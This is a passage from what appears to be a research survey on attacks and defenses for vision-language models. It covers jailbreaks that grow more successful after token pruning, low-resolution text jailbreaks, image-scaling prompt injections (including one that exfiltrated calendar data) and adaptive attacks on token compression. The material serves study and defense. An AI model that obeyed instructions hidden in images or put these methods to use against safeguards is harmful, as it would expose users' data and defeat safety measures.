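Ong tested two prompts as alternatives to masking, but only on the pictures of people. The prompts therefore can't be compared directly with masking, because a model told to ignore the colored table would lose the information it needs. The first prompt began its question with "Ignoring the image". The second asked the model to think step by step, using theory of mind (reasoning about what the other player thinks) and planning ahead. Ong tried the second prompt only on the three open models. The results table shows how many more times per 200 rounds each model defected with an aggressive picture than with a kind one.

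| Model | Ordinary prompt | "Ignoring the image" | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.47 | 0.60 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 10.27 | 6.10 | not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10.30 | 2.53 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 16.50 | 14.27 | 4.37 |
| Pixtral-12B | 18.97 | 15.37 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.57 | −2.27 | −5.40 |

The instruction to ignore the image produced a statistically significant improvement only for GPT-4o. Step-by-step reasoning almost eliminated the gap for Pixtral and cut it by about three-quarters for Qwen2.5-VL, but both models then defected more often than they did with no image and the ordinary prompt. Pixtral's defection rate rose from 37% to about 81% of rounds, and Qwen2.5-VL's rose from 40% to between 57% and 60%.

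How well an instruction works seems to depend on the feature it targets. In *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting*, Gavrikov, Uselis and colleagues (2026) built images in which different features indicate different objects, such as a photograph of one object with the name of another written across it. InternVL3.5-8B chose the photographed object over the written one 56.7% of the time with a neutral prompt, and 98.4% of the time when instructed to go by the object.

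Prompts had little effect when an image combined three pictures, one in each color channel. InternVL3.5-8B chose the picture in the blue channel 14.7% of the time whether or not the prompt asked for it. This suggests that an instruction can steer a model away from planted words more easily than from some other visual features, although color channels are not the same as a shaded table. Gavrikov and colleagues found that several of the features that prompts barely affected were hard to recover from the visual tokens.

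Cherep and colleagues changed the images instead of dropping tokens. They used an image model to even out irrelevant differences between two pictures before a vision-language model compared them. Three passes reduced the advantage of the edited pictures more than one pass did, but some of it remained. This approach suits suggestive scenes better than token dropping does, because lighting and style can affect every patch.

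### Jailbreaks after pruning

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Mitigating Token-Pruning-Induced Vulnerabilities in VLMs* that common pruning methods often keep a harmful request in an image, even though such a request is usually easier to locate than a mood and so might be a better target for token dropping. They measured attack success on LLaVA-1.5-7B using static attacks from MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and JailBreakV-28K. FigStep is the method behind SafeBench's pictures of harmful text, and JailBreakV-28K combines images with jailbreak prompts written for text models.

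Random dropping and the six attention- or text-guided methods removed 75% of the visual tokens. The other two models use query-based compression. General ability in the table is an average over four benchmarks. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its attention over the visual tokens it keeps; lower values mean more concentrated attention.

| Method | Basis for selection | Attack success | General ability | Entropy |
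|---|---|---|---|---|
| No compression | – | 54.0% | 64.5 | 3.39 |
| Random dropping | chance | 52.7% | 63.0 | 3.20 |
| TRIM | question | 62.3% | 63.8 | 2.31 |
| FitPrune | question | 63.1% | 64.3 | 2.21 |
| SparseVLM | question | 62.7% | 61.8 | 2.64 |
| HiPrune | image only | 59.8% | 63.3 | 2.79 |
| PruMerge | image only | 61.9% | 61.1 | 2.51 |
| FasterVLM | image only | 63.2% | 64.3 | 2.74 |
| MQT-LLaVA, 4 tokens | learned queries | 46.8% | 57.5 | not reported |
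| LLaVA-Mini, 1 token | learned queries | 32.0% | 64.6 | not reported |

All six guided methods made attacks more successful, by 6 to 9 percentage points, while random dropping at the same rate changed little. The increase therefore depends on which tokens the methods keep, not just how many they remove. A rule designed to preserve useful content apparently preserves harmful content as well.

Attacks succeeded less often against the two query-based models, but compression may not be the reason, because both were also trained differently from LLaVA-1.5. MQT-LLaVA uses the same family of language model as LLaVA-1.5, but Hu, Dou and colleagues (2024), in *Matryoshka Query Transformer for Large Vision-Language Models*, trained the language model together with the new compression module. MQT-LLaVA can run with any number of visual tokens up to 256, but Wang and colleagues report attack success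 only at 4. Measuring it at 256 as well would have isolated the effect of compression, because the weights would be the same.

LLaVA-Mini differs even more. Before compression, an additional module lets the text tokens absorb information from all the visual tokens (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025). The language model then receives one visual token plus text tokens that already contain visual content, which together carry much more of the image than one token would. The checkpoint released with the paper also has "llama-3.1-8b" in its name, whereas LLaVA-1.5 uses Vicuna. Wang and colleagues don't specify which checkpoint they tested. If it was that one, differences in the language models' safety training could account for part of the drop from 54.0% to 32.0%.

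Extreme compression can also reduce attack success by hiding the request from the model. On MM-SafetyBench, dropping 80% of tokens at random lowered the attack success rate from 59.4% to 55.6%, dropping 95% lowered it to 43.7%, and dropping 99% lowered it to 34.9%. MQT-LLaVA at 4 tokens uses less than 1% as many tokens as LLaVA-1.5, and its general ability is clearly lower. This explanation fits LLaVA-Mini less well, since its general ability matches LLaVA-1.5's.

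### Attention concentration

Wang and colleagues explain the increase in attack success with the way attention weights add up. Suppose some visual tokens carry harmful content and the rest show harmless background. Let *S* be the sum of the exponentials in the softmax over the harmful tokens, and *N* the same sum over the harmless ones. The harmful tokens' share of the attention paid to the image is

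$$\rho = \frac{S}{S+N}$$

If *S* = 2 and *N* = 8, then ρ = 2/10 = 0.2. A method that drops three-quarters of the background and keeps all the harmful tokens leaves *S* at 2 but reduces *N* to 2, so ρ rises to 2/4 = 0.5. Random dropping that removes three-quarters of both groups on average leaves *S* = 0.5 and *N* = 2, so ρ stays at 0.5/2.5 = 0.2.

The result for random dropping assumes that the harmful content is spread over many tokens. If a single token carried all of it, random dropping would remove that token three times out of four, making ρ zero. When the token survived, ρ would rise to about 0.5. The average would be about 0.125, and the outcome for any one image would depend heavily on chance.

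The formula also leaves out the text tokens. Including them can make the effect much smaller, though it doesn't reverse it, and Wang and colleagues argue that the larger denominator wouldn't change their conclusion. If the text tokens contribute 40 in the example, dropping the background raises the harmful tokens' share of all attention only from 4% (2/50) to about 4.5% (2/44). These proportions are realistic for later layers, where Zhang, Fang and colleagues found that the user's instructions receive over 80% of the attention in LLaVA models. In early layers the image receives more attention, so removing the background could matter more.

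Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by varying how evenly attention is spread across the visual tokens that TRIM keeps. They divided those tokens' attention scores by a temperature τ before the softmax, where a higher τ makes the weights more even. As τ fell from 1.9 to its normal value of 1.0, entropy fell from 2.8 to 2.3 and attack success rose from 58% to 65%.

This shows that the distribution of attention affects attack success, but attacks may also have failed more often at high temperatures because the model lost ability. Accuracy on ScienceQA ranged from 60% to 69% in the same experiment. TRIM scores 69.5% at the normal temperature, so the lower values must come from higher temperatures, where attack success was also lower. Changing only the image's scores can also shift attention between the image and the text, so the experiment may have changed more than how concentrated attention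 was within the image.

The entropy figures only partly support the explanation. All six guided methods have lower entropy and higher attack success than the uncompressed model, but among the six, entropy and attack success are only loosely related. FasterVLM, for example, has the highest attack success but the second-highest entropy.

In another test on MM-SafetyBench, Wang and colleagues removed either the foreground or the background of each image:

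| Tokens removed | Attack success | ScienceQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.37% | 69.56% |
| Foreground | 50.00% | 65.25% |
| Background | 65.87% | 69.46% |

This fits their claim that harmful content is mostly in the foreground, but half the attacks succeeded without the foreground. Some of the harmful meaning must have come from the typed prompt or from content the encoder had already mixed into the background tokens. The result of removing the background may not be independent evidence, because both of its figures are identical to TRIM's in the main experiment. If the researchers used TRIM to remove the background, the test repeats the finding it is supposed to explain.

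### Safety-Aware Pruning

Wang and colleagues use this explanation to design a repair, Safety-Aware Pruning (SAP), which runs on top of an existing pruning method and requires no training. It first looks for visual tokens that receive a lot of attention from the text and also point away from a "safe" direction, which the researchers obtain by giving the model an instruction to answer safely and recording its internal vectors. Each kept token *i* gets the score

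$$m_i = \bar{a}_i \left(1 - \cos(v_i, v_{\text{safe}})\right)$$

where $\bar{a}_i$ is its average attention from the text, $v_i$ its vector and $v_{\text{safe}}$ the safe direction. The ten highest-scoring tokens count as harmful.

SAP then restores some randomly chosen tokens that the pruning method had dropped. They replace the lowest-ranked 10% of the kept tokens, about 14 of 144, so the total stays the same. Finally, SAP takes 60% of the attention from the ten harmful tokens and divides it equally among the restored ones. In the example where pruning had raised ρ to 0.5, this would bring it back down to 0.2 if SAP had found all the harmful tokens.

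With SAP, TRIM's average attack success fell from 62.3% to 50.2%, and PruMerge's fell from 61.9% to 44.8%. All five pruning methods tested with SAP had lower attack success than the uncompressed model's 54.0%. General ability changed by about one point or less. TRIM with SAP took 57.2 milliseconds per response, compared with 55.9 without SAP and 94.3 for the uncompressed model.

The background tokens alone contribute little of this protection. On MM-SafetyBench, restoring them without moving attention reduced the attack success rate with TRIM only from 65.9% to 63.9%. Moving attention without restoring tokens reduced it to 53.6%, and doing both reduced it to 52.8%. SAP therefore works mainly by weakening tokens that it identifies as harmful, which requires the kind of recognition that a simple pruning rule was supposed to make unnecessary. Restoring tokens also helped preserve the model's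 ability. On MMBench, a test of general visual understanding, TRIM scored 63.2 when SAP only moved attention and 67.3 when it also restored tokens.

A version of SAP that also weakens harmful text tokens reduced attack success against FasterVLM on MM-SafetyBench from 72.0% to 10.3%, while the version that treats only the image reduced it to 54.6%. Much of these attacks' effect therefore seems to pass through the text tokens, which remain when visual tokens are dropped. Wang and colleagues report no general-ability scores for the version that weakens text tokens, so it could also be making the model refuse or mishandle harmless requests.

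All these results are for an attacker who knows neither the pruning method nor SAP. Wang and colleagues argue that an informed attacker would have to anticipate which tokens each of many possible pruning methods would keep, and that this would take a lot of resources. They didn't test such an attack. The argument is weak if a system always uses the same pruning method, because an attacker who learned the method would have to plan only for that one.

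### Why pruning helped in one study and hurt in another

Gu and colleagues found that OOD-VTP, which also discards the tokens the text attends to least, made models refuse more often. But in both studies, ordinary attention-based pruning made a model less safe against requests written in images. FastV eliminated Qwen2.5-VL's refusals on SafeBench, and TRIM raised attack success on FigStep's similar images from 51.6% to 62.2%. OOD-VTP's different result needs explaining.

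**The pruning layer** is probably the most important difference, because FastV did almost as well as OOD-VTP on SafeBench once it pruned at the same middle layers. In *When Token Pruning is Worse than Random*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much each visual token still contributes at each layer. They kept only that visual token, then removed it too, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer.

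In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the visual tokens' contributions started to even out around layer 9. They had practically vanished by layer 16 on MME, a general test, and by layer 24 on TextVQA, which requires reading. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they had practically vanished by around layer 20 for general questions and layer 27 for reading. Removing every visual token after that point doesn't reduce accuracy, because the text tokens already contain the information needed to answer.

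The visual tokens therefore still affect the answer at layer 13 of Qwen2.5-VL, where OOD-VTP worked best on SafeBench, and pruning them there can weaken the image's influence without hiding the request. Three of the methods that Wang and colleagues tested, HiPrune, PruMerge and FasterVLM, select tokens before the language model processes any, so the tokens they keep influence every layer.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2025) also found in *SafePTR* that the layer matters. Removing the attacking part of the input, either the image or the text, for two to four consecutive layers cut attack success from 67.3% to 4.2%. The most sensitive layers in LLaVA-1.5-7B were 7 and 8, where fewer than 1% of the model's tokens lie unusually far from a safety instruction. This doesn't mean that removing only 1% of the tokens would stop the attacks, because the drop to 4.2% came from removing a whole image or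 text, and the final defense prunes 10% of tokens.

OOD-VTP and FastV may also drop different tokens, despite their similar selection rules. In an example by Gu and colleagues, OOD-VTP removed more of the tokens covering harmful writing than FastV did at the same layer and pruning rate. In two others, OOD-VTP left much of the writing in place when it dropped 25% of the tokens, and the model tended to comply, but the model refused when OOD-VTP dropped 75%. These are individual examples, but they show that the least attended tokens in a middle layer aren't always background. If pruning reduces *S* from 2 to 0.5 and *N* only from 8 to 4, ρ falls from 0.2 to about 0.11, so under the formula, pruning can help when it removes the right tokens.

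The background isn't always harmless either. In a violent scene that Chen, Lyu and colleagues analyzed, the tokens furthest from the safety instruction included armed figures and smoke, but also several inconspicuous background regions. SAP, which shares four authors with SafePTR, treats tokens sampled from the discarded part of an image as benign.

Gu and colleagues' metrics count a harmless but irrelevant answer to a misunderstood request against the defense, whereas Wang and colleagues' attack success rate counts it in the defense's favor. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 harmful requests, complies with 50 and misunderstands 30. If compression makes it misunderstand 20 of the requests it used to comply with, the attack success rate falls from 50% to 30%, while the refusal rate stays at 20%.

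The scoring can't explain the main disagreement, because each result goes against the bias of its own measure. Attack success rose under guided pruning even though misunderstandings would have lowered it, and refusals rose with OOD-VTP even though misunderstandings didn't count toward them. The scoring may explain a smaller contradiction. Gu and colleagues found that removing the tokens most relevant to the text made models much less robust, whereas Wang and colleagues found that removing the foreground made attacks less successful. Both results could come from models that no longer understood the request in the image.

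The two studies tested different models, and random dropping is the only compression method they share, so they can't show how much of OOD-VTP's benefit comes from the layer where it drops tokens and how much from its choice of tokens. Running OOD-VTP on LLaVA-1.5 at several layers, alongside TRIM or SparseVLM, would help separate the two effects.

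## Whether a lower resolution removes the manipulation

Developers can shrink an image before the encoder processes it, which reduces the number of tokens evenly across the scene and avoids choosing which tokens to keep. Shrinking removes fine detail, so it should help when the manipulation is finer than the content the user needs. Faint noise may be that fine, but text in the image often isn't, and some attacks appear only after the image shrinks.

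### Harmful requests at different resolutions

Some developers save tokens by turning long texts into images, because a page of small print can take fewer visual tokens than the same words as text. Song, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Hard to Read, Easy to Jailbreak*, tested how this affects refusals. They wrapped 770 harmful requests in a role-play jailbreak and rendered them in 9-point type at nine resolutions, from 15 to 300 dots per inch (dpi). This type is about 38 pixels high at 300 dpi and 7.5 pixels high at 60 dpi. Three language models judged the responses, and people decided the 4.1% of cases where the models' verdicts differed.

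At 30 dpi or less, the models could read almost nothing, so attacks almost never succeeded. Between 45 and 150 dpi, they generally read over 80% of the characters but refused less often. At 200 dpi or more, they read nearly everything, and attacks succeeded about as often as they did with typed requests. The table gives results for six models from 2025, each at the resolution where attacks worked best.

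| Model | Attack success, typed | Attack success, image | Resolution | Characters read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 42.9% | 60 dpi | 92.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.0% | 40.8% | 60 dpi | 91.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.7% | 32.5% | 60 dpi | 84.9% |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 17.3% | 47.1% | 60 dpi | 77.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 31.4% | 67.4% | 45 dpi | 96.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 47.5% | 57.5% | 150 dpi | 98.1% |

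An attacker can send a 60-dpi image directly, but a system can also create one by accident if it shrinks a 240-dpi page to a quarter of its width and height. This would move the page from the resolution range where models refuse about as often as they do for typed requests to the range where attacks work best.

The comparison with typed text combines two changes, because the request moves into an image and also becomes harder to read. Moving it can be enough to weaken refusals. In *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026), attacks on the reasoning model LLaVA-CoT, which had also received written safety guidance, rose from 0% to 51.5% when the harmful instruction appeared in an image instead of the text. For two models, Song and colleagues' results separate the effects of the image, its resolution and the role play:

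| Form of the request | Doubao, plain | Doubao, role play | Qwen3-VL, plain | Qwen3-VL, role play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed | 0% | 17.3% | 0% | 31.4% |
| High-resolution image | 3.5% | 5.2% | 3.1% | 35.1% |
| Low-resolution image | 9.2% | 47.1% | 11.7% | 67.4% |

With role play, most of the increase in attack success comes from the lower resolution. Without role play, low resolution still raises the success rate, but by only 6 to 9 percentage points. The headline figures of 40% to 70% therefore measure low resolution combined with a jailbreak that already worked on some models, not the effect of blurry text alone.

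The effect also depends on the attack. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) tested a jailbreak that uses text embedded in a grid of 12 images. Lowering the resolution while keeping the text readable reduced the jailbreak's average success rate only from 48.1% to 47.5% on the smallest Qwen3-VL model and from 57.6% to 54.0% on the largest.

### Why refusals weaken

Song and colleagues propose that deciphering unclear letters uses up processing that would otherwise go into recognizing harm, which they call cognitive overload. They looked for signs of this with probes, simple classifiers that estimate from one layer's internal vector whether a request is harmful. They trained one probe per layer on 120 harmful and 120 harmless typed texts, then ran the probes unchanged on images. For sharp images, the probes detected harm in early layers. For images from the middle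 zone, the early layers looked much as they do for harmless requests, and the probes detected harm only in later layers. Earlier studies suggest that refusals depend mainly on early layers, in which case the harm would register too late.

This is reasonable evidence of a delay but weaker evidence of overload. Turning blurred shapes into words may take more layers, and until that happens there is no meaning, harmful or otherwise, for a probe to detect. The researchers could have tested whether the delay causes the failures by restoring the missing signal in the early layers and checking whether refusals returned, but they report no such experiment.

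Their other tests narrow down the cause without settling it. They added blank space to the low-resolution images until they used as many tokens as the high-resolution ones, about eight to ten times more. Attacks still succeeded 42.1% of the time on Doubao and 69.4% on Qwen3-VL, so a small total number of tokens isn't the cause. But the blank space left each letter with the same few pixels. In another test, blurring 300-dpi images raised attack success from 3.5% to 46.9% on Doubao and from 8.1% to 64.9% on Qwen3-VL. Noise, distortion and covering parts of the text had much smaller effects, and attacks succeeded at most 17.8% of the time.

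Two other papers suggest explanations that don't require competition for processing. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) proposes that refusals increase with the amount of safety-relevant text a model reads from an image. At 60 dpi, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misread about one word in nine. If those words included the ones that normally trigger a refusal, the model might still infer enough from context to answer. Measuring attack success only on images that a model transcribed perfectly would test this.

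*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that attaching a blank image makes some models refuse more and others less. A blank image contains nothing to decipher, so refusals can shift even when nothing is hard to read. However, this effect can't fully explain the three zones, because small and large images shifted a given model's refusals in the same direction.

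### Transcribing before judging

Song and colleagues' remedy makes the model work in stages. It first transcribes the text in the image, then judges whether the transcription is harmful, and only then answers or refuses. If *I* is the image, *T* the transcription, *S* the safety judgment and *R* the response, the procedure is meant to work as

$$P(R, S, T \mid I) = P(T \mid I)\; P(S \mid T)\; P(R \mid S, T)$$

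Ideally, the safety judgment depends on the image only through the transcription, a form of input that safety training covers well. In practice, the model performs all three stages in one response with the image still in its input, so the image could also affect the judgment directly.

On Qwen3-VL, the procedure reduced attack success from 67.4% to about 4%. On 300 ordinary document-reading tasks, it caused no refusals and improved the answers of all three models tested. It also made responses about twice as long on average.

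The result fits the overload hypothesis but doesn't confirm it, because the procedure also includes an instruction to check for harm. That instruction alone might have increased refusals, and Song and colleagues don't report testing it separately from transcription. The procedure could work as a defense even if the hypothesis is wrong, but only if the model can read the text. The model read it better than the conventional text-recognition program the researchers tried, which read only 67.7% of the characters in the middle zone. A separate filter built on that program could therefore miss words that the vision-language model understands.

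### Pictures that change when a system shrinks them

In an image-scaling attack, the attacker makes a picture that shows one thing at full size and another after a system shrinks it. The attack works because some downscalers compute each new pixel from only a few of the original ones. The simplest kind copies pixels at regular intervals and ignores the rest.

Suppose a downscaler keeps every fourth pixel of a row of 12 light gray pixels, each with a brightness of 200 on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). An attacker turns the fourth and twelfth pixels black.

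| Row | Brightness |
|---|---|
| Original | 200 200 200 200, 200 200 200 200, 200 200 200 200 |
| Altered | 200 200 200 0, 200 200 200 200, 200 200 200 0 |
| Altered, keeping every fourth pixel | 0, 200, 0 |
| Altered, averaging each group of four | 150, 200, 150 |

The attacker changed two pixels in twelve, but the shrunken row is two-thirds black. Area averaging blocks this by giving every pixel in a group the same weight. One black pixel lowers its group's average only from 200 to 150. The attacker would have to blacken all four pixels to make the average black, and that would be visible at full size. In a two-dimensional picture shrunk by the same factor, each group has 16 pixels, so one black pixel lowers the average only to 187.5.

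Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, give a bound on the share *r* of original pixels that a downscaler uses:

$$r \le \frac{\sigma_h \sigma_v}{\beta_h \beta_v}$$

Here $\beta_h$ and $\beta_v$ are the factors by which the image shrinks horizontally and vertically, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_v$ are the numbers of pixels the downscaler combines in each direction. A bilinear downscaler that always combines two pixels in each direction uses at most 4% of an image's pixels when it shrinks each side tenfold. The attacker can lower this share by starting from a larger image. With area averaging, σ grows with β, so the downscaler always uses every pixel.

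The same weakness affects ordinary pictures, where sampling a fine pattern too sparsely produces a false, coarser one (aliasing). Anti-aliasing methods such as area averaging reduce this by blending neighboring pixels before or during shrinking.

### From hidden pictures to hidden instructions

*Seeing is not believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) showed that a program could automatically generate pictures that show a different image when shrunk, and tested them on several computer-vision applications. Quiring and colleagues then traced the attack to sparse sampling and checked three common imaging libraries. When OpenCV or TensorFlow shrank a picture more than fivefold, most of the 36 participants in a study didn't notice the hidden image at full size. The participants always noticed it with the bilinear and bicubic methods in the library Pillow, which use more pixels as the shrinking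 factor grows.

Area averaging also withstood attacks designed for it. These attacks always produced the intended picture after shrinking, but they had to overwrite so much of the original that the manipulation was always visible. Few preprocessing defenses have survived a serious adaptive test. Quiring and colleagues attribute this defense's success to the simplicity of scaling, which, unlike a neural network, can be analyzed completely.

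Anti-aliasing when shrinking an image can prevent most attacks that hide a second image inside it, and it only slightly reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures. In *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, Lohn (2020) made 1,000 images, each with one photograph hidden inside another, and gave them to a classifier. With TensorFlow's default settings, the classifier correctly identified the hidden photograph in 86.6% of cases and the visible one in 0.2%. With anti-aliasing, it identified the hidden photograph in 0.3% of cases and the visible one in 82.1%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 86.9% to 85.0%. The attack also depended on the exact target size, since a second classifier with smaller inputs never identified the hidden photographs. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) found that defenders can reliably detect attacks that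 replace the whole shrunken image, even when the attacker knows about the detector.

Production systems were still vulnerable in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), in which the security company Trail of Bits hid instructions in images that became readable only after downscaling. The attack worked on Google's Gemini through several interfaces, on Google Assistant and on the AI service Genspark. In one demonstration, a user gave Google's command-line tool a harmless-looking picture, and the model sent the user's calendar data to the attacker. The tool's settings allowed it to do this without asking the user.

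The user couldn't notice the attack because the tool didn't preview the shrunken image. Another affected product, Vertex AI Studio, displayed the full-size picture while the model received the smaller one. Trail of Bits recommend limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, or at least showing users what the model receives. They consider it more important to prevent text in an image from triggering sensitive actions without the user's confirmation.

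Zeeshan and Satti (2025), in *Chameleon*, added a feedback loop that revises the picture after each response from the model. They report a success rate of 84.5% on Gemini 2.5 Flash in their summary and 87% to 91% in their results, compared with 32.1% for static attacks. The evidence is thin, since it comes from one model and 20 images. It is also unclear how much the attack depends on scaling. It succeeded 86% to 92% of the time across different downscaling methods, whereas attacks that exploit sparse sampling usually have to match the downscaling method used. The average change to the pictures was equivalent to about 18 to 22 brightness levels per color value, more than the limit of 16 common in tests of ordinary adversarial noise, so some of the successes may have come from that kind of noise.

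### Writing that averaging reveals

Area averaging doesn't help when the hidden message is coarser than the detail that averaging removes. Suppose the first and third groups of pixels in a row have brightness values of 60, 140, 60, 140, and the group between them has 100, 180, 100, 180. At full size, the differences of 80 between neighboring pixels obscure the difference of 40 between groups. Averaging each group turns the row into 100, 140, 100, which removes the texture and leaves the hidden pattern.

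Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026) applied this principle to written instructions in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. They generated pictures of textured scenes, such as foliage or woven fabric, with writing built into the larger shapes. An attack counted as successful if a model didn't report the writing at 512×512 pixels but did report it after the image was shrunk. The average success rate across four commercial models was 58.75% at 64×64 pixels, 17.68% at 128×128, 6.85% at 224×224 and 5.60% at 336×336. The attack is therefore mainly a danger for systems that shrink images severely, and it mostly fails at 336×336, the input size of LLaVA-1.5.

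A model can also read an instruction without following it. When Zhao, Ji and colleagues put the pictures on web pages, Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.67% of cases but took a harmful action in only 4.00%, compared with 2.33% for the baseline.

In a separate test, the attack succeeded on 68% of the pictures without a defense and on 67% to 69% with generic filters (area averaging, median filtering, JPEG compression or blurring). A detector that compares the full-size picture with nine smaller versions was more effective. It rejects the picture if writing appears only in the smaller versions, which reduced the attack's success rate from 61.4% to 24.3%, and it rejected none of 70 clean pictures. The detector protects by examining more versions of the picture rather than by compressing the input.

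### Visible instructions

An attacker who expects no person to inspect an image doesn't need to hide anything. In *Repeat-After-Me*, Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026) wrote a line of text across the top of scanned documents while the user asked an unrelated question about the page. The text told the model how to begin its response, and an attack counted as successful only if the model then issued the exact software command the attacker had specified. They refined the wording against each undefended model, then tested the finished images with several defenses in place.

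| Defense | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 47% | 85% |
| Strong JPEG compression | 21% | 24% | 65% |
| Halving the resolution, then enlarging again | 4% | 25% | 57% |
| Adding a transcript marked as untrusted | 21% | 6% | 5% |

Lower quality helped on every model, but only GPT-5.5 came close to resisting the attack. The tests of letter size help explain why losing detail protected Gemini least. With letters 8 pixels high and no defense, the attack succeeded 76% of the time on Gemini, compared with 5% on GPT-5.5 and 7% on Claude. The transcript, which a second model produced, worked better than either form of compression on Claude and Gemini.

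Chen, Tsai and colleagues state that they ran no adaptive attack on any of these defenses. An attacker who expected the image's resolution to be halved could refine the wording on shrunken images, or use larger letters where the page had room.

Low resolution made these attacks less successful but made Song and colleagues' attacks more successful. This is probably because a command can fail if the model misreads a single character in a name or value, whereas the model only has to understand a harmful request well enough to answer it. A harmful request is also more likely to succeed if the model doesn't recognize it as harmful. The two studies also used different models, and no experiment has tested this explanation directly.

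### Fine noise

Shrinking an image should be most effective at weakening noise that varies from pixel to pixel. Averaging *n* independent random changes reduces their typical size by a factor of √*n*, so averaging 4×4 blocks leaves a quarter of the original strength. An attacker who knows about the averaging can avoid this by changing all 16 pixels in a block by the same amount. If each pixel can change by at most 16 brightness levels, alternating changes of +16 and −16 average to zero, but a uniform change of +16 remains in full. Averaging therefore leaves the attacker fewer pixels to control, but doesn't reduce how much each one can change. JPEG compression similarly protected image classifiers mainly against noise that wasn't designed to withstand it.

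A downscaler that samples few pixels can make a system more vulnerable than having no downscaler, because an attacker can concentrate the noise on the sampled pixels and change the picture less overall. In *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2021) attacked a classifier without using its weights, with up to 10,000 queries per image. At a fixed noise limit, adjusted for image size, the attack succeeded on 33% of images when it targeted the classifier directly, and on 74% when the system first shrank the picture threefold and the attack exploited that step.

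Defenses that stopped hidden pictures didn't always stop hidden noise. Quiring and colleagues proposed a median filter, which replaces each pixel the downscaler uses with the median of the pixels around it. An attacker has to rewrite about half of the surrounding pixels to change that value a lot, but needs to change much less to shift it slightly. With this filter in place, the noise attack still succeeded on 39.2% of images. Gao and colleagues tested five scaling defenses, and only one removed the attacker's extra advantage. That defense picks replacement pixels at random, which on average gives every pixel equal weight.

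Whether shrinking an image protects a model depends on how the downscaler works and how large the manipulative details are. Sparse sampling lets attackers hide a picture in the few pixels that are kept, an attack that wouldn't work on the full-size image. Averaging prevents this and can weaken fine noise, but it does little against large, legible writing and can reveal writing hidden in coarse shapes. Harmful requests written in an image are most dangerous at resolutions where the model can still read the text, but with difficulty. Developers who want to save as many tokens as possible without losing content are likely to choose a resolution in that range.

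## Whether the protection survives an attacker who plans for compression

The OOD-VTP, GTM and DTR papers each report attempts to get around their own defense. In 2026, other researchers published attacks on token compression itself. Some corrupt the tokens that the system will keep, while others leave the useful tokens mostly intact but make the system drop them. Both are possible because the usual compression rules rank tokens by scores that depend on pixels the attacker controls.

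### Damaging the tokens that survive

VEAttack, an existing attack on image encoders, adds faint noise that pushes all of an image's visual tokens away from their original vectors. The attacker needs the encoder but not the language model or the user's question. When a system compresses its input by dropping some of these tokens, much of the attack's effort is wasted on the dropped tokens.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues measured the waste by restricting VEAttack to the tokens with the highest attention. They ran LLaVA with VisionZip on VQA-v2, a set of general questions about photographs. When the model kept 16 tokens, the ordinary attack left it 49.7% accurate, and attacking only the top 16 lowered this to 44.4%. But wrongly guessing how many tokens the model keeps could weaken the attack. When the model kept 192 tokens, attacking only the top 16 left it 60.4% accurate, compared with 55.7% under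 the ordinary attack.

Their own attack, CAGE, deals with an unknown budget by averaging over the plausible ones. Let $r_i$ be the number of tokens that rank above token *i*. The token survives if the budget *K* is larger than $r_i$, so its survival probability is

$$\pi_i = P(K > r_i)$$

Suppose the attacker considers every budget from 16 to 192 equally likely, which makes 177 possible budgets. A token with 100 others above it survives under the 92 budgets from 101 to 192, so its probability is 92/177 ≈ 0.52. The top 16 tokens always survive, and a token with 192 or more above it never does. CAGE searches for the noise that maximizes the average distortion, weighted by these probabilities:

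$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i \pi_i d_i}{\sum_i \pi_i}$$

Here $d_i$ is one minus the cosine similarity between the token's original and altered vectors. A second term raises the importance scores of the most distorted tokens, so the system is more likely to keep them.

The next table gives LLaVA's accuracy on the reading benchmark TextVQA with 64 visual tokens. No color value changed by more than 2/255, an eighth of the common limit of 16/255.

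| Compression method | Clean images | VEAttack | CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisionZip | 54.8% | 32.0% | 18.3% |
| VisPruner | 54.6% | 31.0% | 18.9% |
| DivPrune | 50.1% | 29.5% | 21.2% |
| FlowCut | 54.7% | 31.6% | 18.3% |
| PruMerge | 52.8% | 31.5% | 17.7% |
| Average | 53.4% | 31.1% | 18.9% |

The apparent effect of compression depends on the attack. With all 576 tokens, the model scored 57.5% on clean images, 34.7% under VEAttack and 26.5% under CAGE. Cutting to 64 tokens lowered the score by 4.1 points on clean images, 3.6 under VEAttack and 7.6 under CAGE. A developer who ran only VEAttack would conclude that compression adds no weakness of its own, because the score fell by no more than it did on clean images.

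DivPrune held up best, probably because it picks tokens that differ from one another, whereas CAGE uses attention to predict which tokens will survive. An attacker who expected DivPrune could base that prediction on diversity instead, but Zhang, Liu and colleagues didn't try this.

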